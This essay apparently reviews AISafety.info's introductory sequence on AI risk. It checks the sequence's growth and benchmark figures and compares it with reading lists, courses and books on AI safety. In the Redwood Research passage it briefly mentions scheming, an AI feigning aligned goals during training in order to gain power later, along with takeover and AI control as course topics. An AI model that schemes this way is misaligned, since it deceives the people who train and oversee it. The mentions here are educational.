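Epoch directly estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows 4 to 5 times a year, which is higher than 3.5. The host cites this finding in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview with the head of Epoch. AISafety.info links to the same finding in a footnote to support its statement that the largest models of 2024 used billions of times more computing power than those of 2010. Over fourteen years, growth of 3.5 times a year multiplies computing power by about 40 million, while growth of 4.5 times a year multiplies it by about 1.4 billion. The statement about the past therefore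 fits Epoch's direct estimate but not the yearly rates a few lines above it.

The numbers may still be compatible. Growth could have been faster early in the period, or developers could have got more out of each chip in ways the price figure leaves out, such as using less precise arithmetic. But a reader who does the multiplication will be puzzled, and one more sentence explaining the discrepancy would have prevented that.

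Estimates that include software differ more. The think tank CFG puts the combined gain from computing power and better algorithms at 12 to 15 times a year, which matches Epoch's 4 to 5 for computing power multiplied by the article's 3 for algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the article's figure. Multiplied by Epoch's figure, that would give 24 to 30 times. Algorithmic progress is hard to measure, so none of these estimates is precise, but the article's combined figure of 10.5 is now at the low end.

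These figures don't mean that AI becomes ten or thirty times as intelligent each year. An EA Forum reader made this objection, arguing that growing inputs are not evidence of growing abilities. AISafety.info agreed and added that this is why the success of scaling was so surprising. The same article gives separate evidence of ability by describing things AI can now do and its test results.

One of those results is noticeably out of date. The article gives a doubling time of seven months for AI's "horizon length", which the research organisation METR measures. This is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, which uses METR's data up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, or a little over four months. The horizon grows about 3.3 times in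 a year at the article's rate and about sevenfold at the newer rate. By April 2026 it had reached roughly 17 hours, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

The writers also mention Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions from many fields that are hard even for experts. When Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the first results in early 2025, models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. The writers said in April that progress had been "only modest", then joked that they hadn't checked in the past hour. Both remarks were still in the LessWrong copy in November 2026. Because the sentence gives its date, it remains accurate, but it doesn't cover the systems of late 2026. The same copy also says GPT-4o powers ChatGPT, though OpenAI has since replaced that model several times.

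Most of these outdated details make AI progress look slower than it is, so they don't weaken the article's conclusion. But one reader thought the claim that AI can drive cars was too strong. The reader argued on the EA Forum that self-driving companies have a long record of missed deadlines and keep their most informative data secret, including how often people have to intervene remotely. The team had relied mainly on figures from the driverless taxi company Waymo and on reports from people in San Francisco. The figures looked impressive, at 17,000 miles without human interruption, but a team member worried that Waymo didn't always count remote help as an interruption. The team removed the claim from the site until it could investigate further.

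This was careful, but probably more than the objection required. Waymo's cars were carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, which no company had managed ten years earlier, even if staff sometimes helped remotely. The team could have kept the claim and mentioned the remote help.

The episode also left different versions of the article in circulation. The team said it would update the EA Forum copy once to match the site, but would not keep doing so. In October 2026 that copy still named GPT-4 and attributed progress to "rapid scaling of the resources going into it". The newer wording in the LessWrong copy uses "factors" instead of "resources", which is more accurate because better software isn't a resource in the way that money is. The LessWrong copy also includes a new footnote explaining that a language model plays chess at an intermediate level only with the right prompting,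 examples or extra training, but it still lists driving among the things AI can do, followed by "For real this time." Both copies open with a notice directing readers to the website for the latest version.

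## Comparison with reading lists, courses and other introductions

AISafety.info's sequence is one of many introductions to AI risk available in 2026, and the site keeps a long list of others. The *AI Futurism Reading List* is more demanding than the sequence and comes from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs a free online course for the general public, *The Future of AI*, and a much longer course, *AGI Strategy*, for people who may want to work on the problem. Lens Academy, which launched in early 2026, teaches beginners with the help of an AI tutor. Nicky Case, who makes online explainers and small games, wrote and illustrated *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*.

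The times in the table come from the organisations' own estimates. Redwood's total is four weeks at just under eight hours a week, and Lens Academy's is six weeks at about five hours a week.

| Introduction | Total time | Order | Knowledge assumed | Conclusion | Who answers questions | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence | 42–70 minutes | Fixed, though each article stands alone | None | Catastrophe is possible and calls for action | Stampy, the site's chatbot | Courses, communities, volunteering, donations |
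| AISafety.info's reading list | About 11 hours for the six top picks | Free | Varies | Varies by author | Stampy | More reading or a course |
| Redwood Research's reading list | Up to 32 hours | Four weekly topics | Considerable | Readers make their own estimates | Other members of a reading group | Exercises and optional readings |
| BlueDot Impact's short course | 90 minutes | Self-paced | None | Broad overview | No teacher | Ways to contribute |
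| BlueDot Impact's long course | 25 hours | Fixed, with some choice of topic | Some earlier reading | AI needs steering, by several possible strategies | An expert and about eight other students | A personal plan |
| Lens Academy's beginner course | About 30 hours | Fixed | None | Very firm | An AI tutor and a weekly group | Careers coaching |
| *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* | Three long parts | Fixed, with optional digressions | None | Several serious dangers, disputed solutions | Nobody, but many notes | Optional flashcards |

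### Choosing from a list

AISafety.info's reading list begins with six top recommendations and sorts most of the rest by length or format. The first three are a short essay by Nate Soares, an article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and a longer piece by Benjamin Hilton. They take 10, 15 and 45 minutes to read, or 70 minutes in total, which is the longest the sequence takes.

That reader would get the case from Bengio and Hinton directly, while a reader of the sequence learns in article 12 that they are worried. But the three introductions are separate, so someone who reads all three will probably go through the basics three times, in different terms, and will have to work out alone where the authors disagree.

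The list is better than the sequence at pointing to dissent, because it links near the top to a page of arguments that AI safety might be less important. But the list is harder to keep current. AISafety.info warns that some of the introductions are more than five years old, and that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has little about deep learning, the method behind modern AI. A newcomer can't easily tell which of the other items are outdated.

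Redwood Research compiled its reading list for fellows in a programme on AI strategy. The list is divided into four weeks, which cover when powerful AI will arrive and how quickly, how misaligned AI might take over, how to control AI that nobody can trust, and how companies and governments should act. Stars mark the most important readings, for people who have only about an hour. The two starred pieces in the second week take 25 and 40 minutes.

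The sequence has no exercises like Redwood's, which would be a useful addition. Redwood's readers enter their own assumptions into an online model of AI progress and share the resulting forecast. They also estimate the chance of scheming, in which an AI pretends during training to have the goals its makers want so that it can gain power later. The optional readings include a rebuttal of one of the main arguments for expecting scheming.

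Redwood can ask for such estimates because its readers already know the vocabulary. Someone who has never heard of alignment would struggle with the first week, which covers competing models of how fast AI could improve itself. In *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures* (2026), Lens Academy offered a six-week course based on Redwood's list, called the course advanced, and recommended it to people who had just finished an introductory course.

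### An illustrated guide

*AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* has an audience much closer to the sequence's. Case published the first two parts in 2024 and the last in December 2025. They cover AI's past and possible futures, then the problems, then the proposed solutions, with comics about a robot "catboy maid".

Case organizes the subject around two contrasts. The first is between logic, meaning step-by-step reasoning, and intuition, meaning instant recognition, such as seeing that a picture shows a cat. Early AI had only logic, and systems after 2000 were much better at intuition. The second contrast is between problems in the AI and problems in the humans who use it.

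Case's guide is also broader than the sequence. It gives bioterrorism and AI-assisted dictatorship a prominent place, partly because it is hard to convince people of a danger that has never happened, like extinction. AISafety.info leaves such misuse to article 10, after the main argument. A reader who doubts that AI will ever have its own goals therefore has more reason to keep reading Case's guide.

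Case puts digressions in sections that open when the reader clicks on them, a layout that a commenter recommended to the AISafety.info team. One of them also shows a good way to handle outdated claims. In May 2024 Case wrote that image generators couldn't reliably draw four objects in the right arrangement. In December 2025 Case left the passage in place, added that it was now false, and included a correct picture that ChatGPT drew on its first attempt. Seeing both versions gives readers a better sense of how fast AI is improving than a quiet correction would have.

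*AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* also has flashcards, which repeat at increasing intervals. A LessWrong commenter was glad that Case had tried them but guessed that few people would use them, and found the guide far more detailed than expected. AISafety.info's reading list puts it among the longer introductions, so it is less suitable for a busy layperson who might spend an hour on the subject.

### Courses and teachers

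BlueDot's short course takes only a little longer than the sequence, and anyone can start it immediately. Students try AI systems in their browser. This is probably a better way to show what AI can do than the descriptions in AISafety.info's first article, which go out of date. But the course is about AI's effects on society in general, so a reader who wants to know why anyone expects extinction will get a more direct answer from the sequence.

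*AGI Strategy* takes at least twenty times as long as the sequence. Students do three hours of reading and writing for each two-hour discussion. BlueDot Impact describes its intended students as people who have read some essays and "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan". AISafety.info argues for nearly the same view in article 13, so the course begins roughly where the sequence ends.

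The two also emphasize different dangers. BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future*, the course's opening page as of April 2026, lists four threats that students can study in depth: concentration of power, the gradual disempowerment of humanity, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. Most of the AISafety.info sequence is about a takeover by misaligned AI, which is not one of the four, though BlueDot's students survey the whole range of threats before they choose.

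BlueDot spends much more time on what students should do next. Its final unit has 2 hours and 45 minutes of work on choosing a focus, exploring it and making a plan, while AISafety.info has one article that takes a few minutes to read. A graduate who works on science and innovation in Nigeria wrote in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course* that the course moves deliberately from understanding the situation to "what one can do, not just what one can say".

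BlueDot does not admit everyone who applies to its courses. In August 2026 Dillan Watson, who had applied for a cohort and not been admitted, announced a *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*. AISafety.info's *Browse our introductory content* already recommended BlueDot's courses on alignment and governance, and advised rejected applicants to study the material on their own. It also advised students to read other views, so that people in the field don't all end up thinking alike.

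Lens Academy accepts everyone and aims to teach each additional student for less than $10. In its launch post, the team complains that most introductions cover many topics shallowly, so people finish them unable to explain why alignment is hard. The AISafety.info sequence keeps to one main argument, but its readers may also have trouble explaining it afterwards.

Lens had put 20 students through a seven-week trial by the spring of 2026. In June, *Learn about the risks of superintelligence* advertised its six-week course for beginners. *Reflections on Lens Academy* (punith, 2026), written by a participant, describes how the course works. After each chapter, students write down whatever they can remember without looking back. They then note what confused them and which claims they doubted before answering questions about the arguments. An AI tutor comments on their reasoning. Each student also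 has a partner who checks that they have done the reading, and the group meets once a week.

Readers of the sequence can ask Stampy questions, but they first have to notice that they have misunderstood something. Someone could finish article 7 thinking that an AI would have to hate people to harm them, and never ask about it. The Lens tutor asks students to explain ideas in their own words, which gives it a chance to catch mistakes like this.

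### A book with a firm thesis

The course is built around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book's thesis is that if anyone creates superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. The AISafety.info team, by contrast, writes that AI "may defeat us".

A firm thesis gives a discussion group something definite to argue against and makes clear what its authors would have to give up if one step of their argument failed. But a reader who rejects one step may dismiss the whole subject. The sequence is less likely to have this effect, because its case for action still holds if the reader thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

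The two teams also want different things from their readers. In *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies*, Lens Academy expects the book to convince enough people to bring about a global pause in the development of superintelligence. AISafety.info's *What are some simple things I can do to contribute to AI safety?* mostly suggests personal actions, such as taking a course, joining a local group or donating.

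### Evidence that introductions persuade or teach

The Lens team says its chosen book gets newcomers to care about the alignment problem more reliably than any other resource they know of. The evidence is thin. One of the course's creators ran a trial book club and saw "remarkable subjective success". Several people who asked for a guidance call from AI Safety Quest, a group that advises newcomers, mentioned the book as a reason for their interest.

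People who lose interest after two chapters don't ask for a call about AI safety, so the number of callers doesn't show the book's success rate. Ten callers could come from a hundred readers or a hundred thousand. It would be more informative to randomly assign people to the book or the sequence and ask them all about their views before and after, including those who gave up partway.

Lens also thinks that the book works less well on people already in the field, because it uses parables and analogies and doesn't explain the evidence in depth. After one insider replied that they liked the book, this claim was narrowed to insiders who consider catastrophe unlikely. A simpler explanation for these insiders' lack of enthusiasm is that they had already heard the arguments, and people seldom change their minds when they hear a familiar argument again.

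The book is a little awkward as a choice for a school that wants its students to be able to explain why alignment is hard. By Lens's own account, the book makes its claims intuitive without fully explaining what supports them. The tutor and the discussions may well make up for this. Lens already sets AI-marked tests, so it could check by giving the same test at the start and end of the course, and also to people who had only read the book.

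The praise from punith is evidence about the course's teaching, since punith already believed that AI safety mattered and says the course did not change that. Knowing that a recall exercise would follow each chapter made it harder for punith to read passively. This is one person's impression, but the AISafety.info team could easily test the idea by adding an optional question at the end of each article.

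BlueDot Impact uses a different measure, its graduates' careers. According to a copy of its homepage kept by Longterm Wiki, 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. BlueDot looks for applicants with drive, and some of them would have found such work anyway. Comparing graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show much better what the course adds. Even that comparison would be of little use in judging AISafety.info's sequence, which is mainly for people who don't plan to change careers.

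Vael Gates asked in 2022 which AI safety materials machine-learning researchers find compelling, but researchers are not a good stand-in for AISafety.info's readers. They can follow technical arguments that most of those readers couldn't, and may be impatient with the analogies that help a layperson.

### What people recommend

In February 2026, Geoffrey Miller posted *Best short introductions to AI safety and alignment* on the EA Forum, asking for readings to give Oxford undergraduates studying philosophy, politics and economics. He wanted the readings to be recent, vivid, non-technical and reputable, and ideally under 4,000 words.

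Two people suggested the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook. One of them, a pianist with no scientific training since school, had found it easy to understand. Others proposed videos by Rational Animations and Rob Miles. The commenter with the longest reply mainly recommended articles from 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and warned that a fierce essay by Yudkowsky in *Time* could strike a newcomer as a "crazy man ranting". AISafety.info came last in that reply. The commenter thought its arguments were good and liked that people could explore them at their own pace, but was unsure whether it suited a reading list.

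"Explore" describes the old question-and-answer site better than it describes either new introduction. The short version would have nearly met Miller's requirements, since it is recent, non-technical and takes 16 minutes to read (about 3,800 words at a typical speed of 240 words a minute). But the same commenter liked another short introduction while noting that it "doesn't come with much credibility", and an article by a little-known web team would have the same problem at Oxford.

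In September another member of the EA Forum asked where to point newcomers who want to get involved in AI safety. Commenters said that sending links works badly. A short list is too general, and a specific one soon becomes very long because the right next step depends on a person's career, seniority and location. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date. Nobody mentioned AISafety.info's introductions, though one person wondered how well Stampy and two other AI advisers would make personal recommendations.

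These threads had only a few replies each, so they can't show how often people recommend the sequence in private. In a comment on *New homepage for AI safety resources* (2025), one of the guides at AI Safety Quest said that the resource they share most often is AISafety.com, a separate project with a similar name. It is a directory of courses, communities and funders for people who have already decided they want to help.
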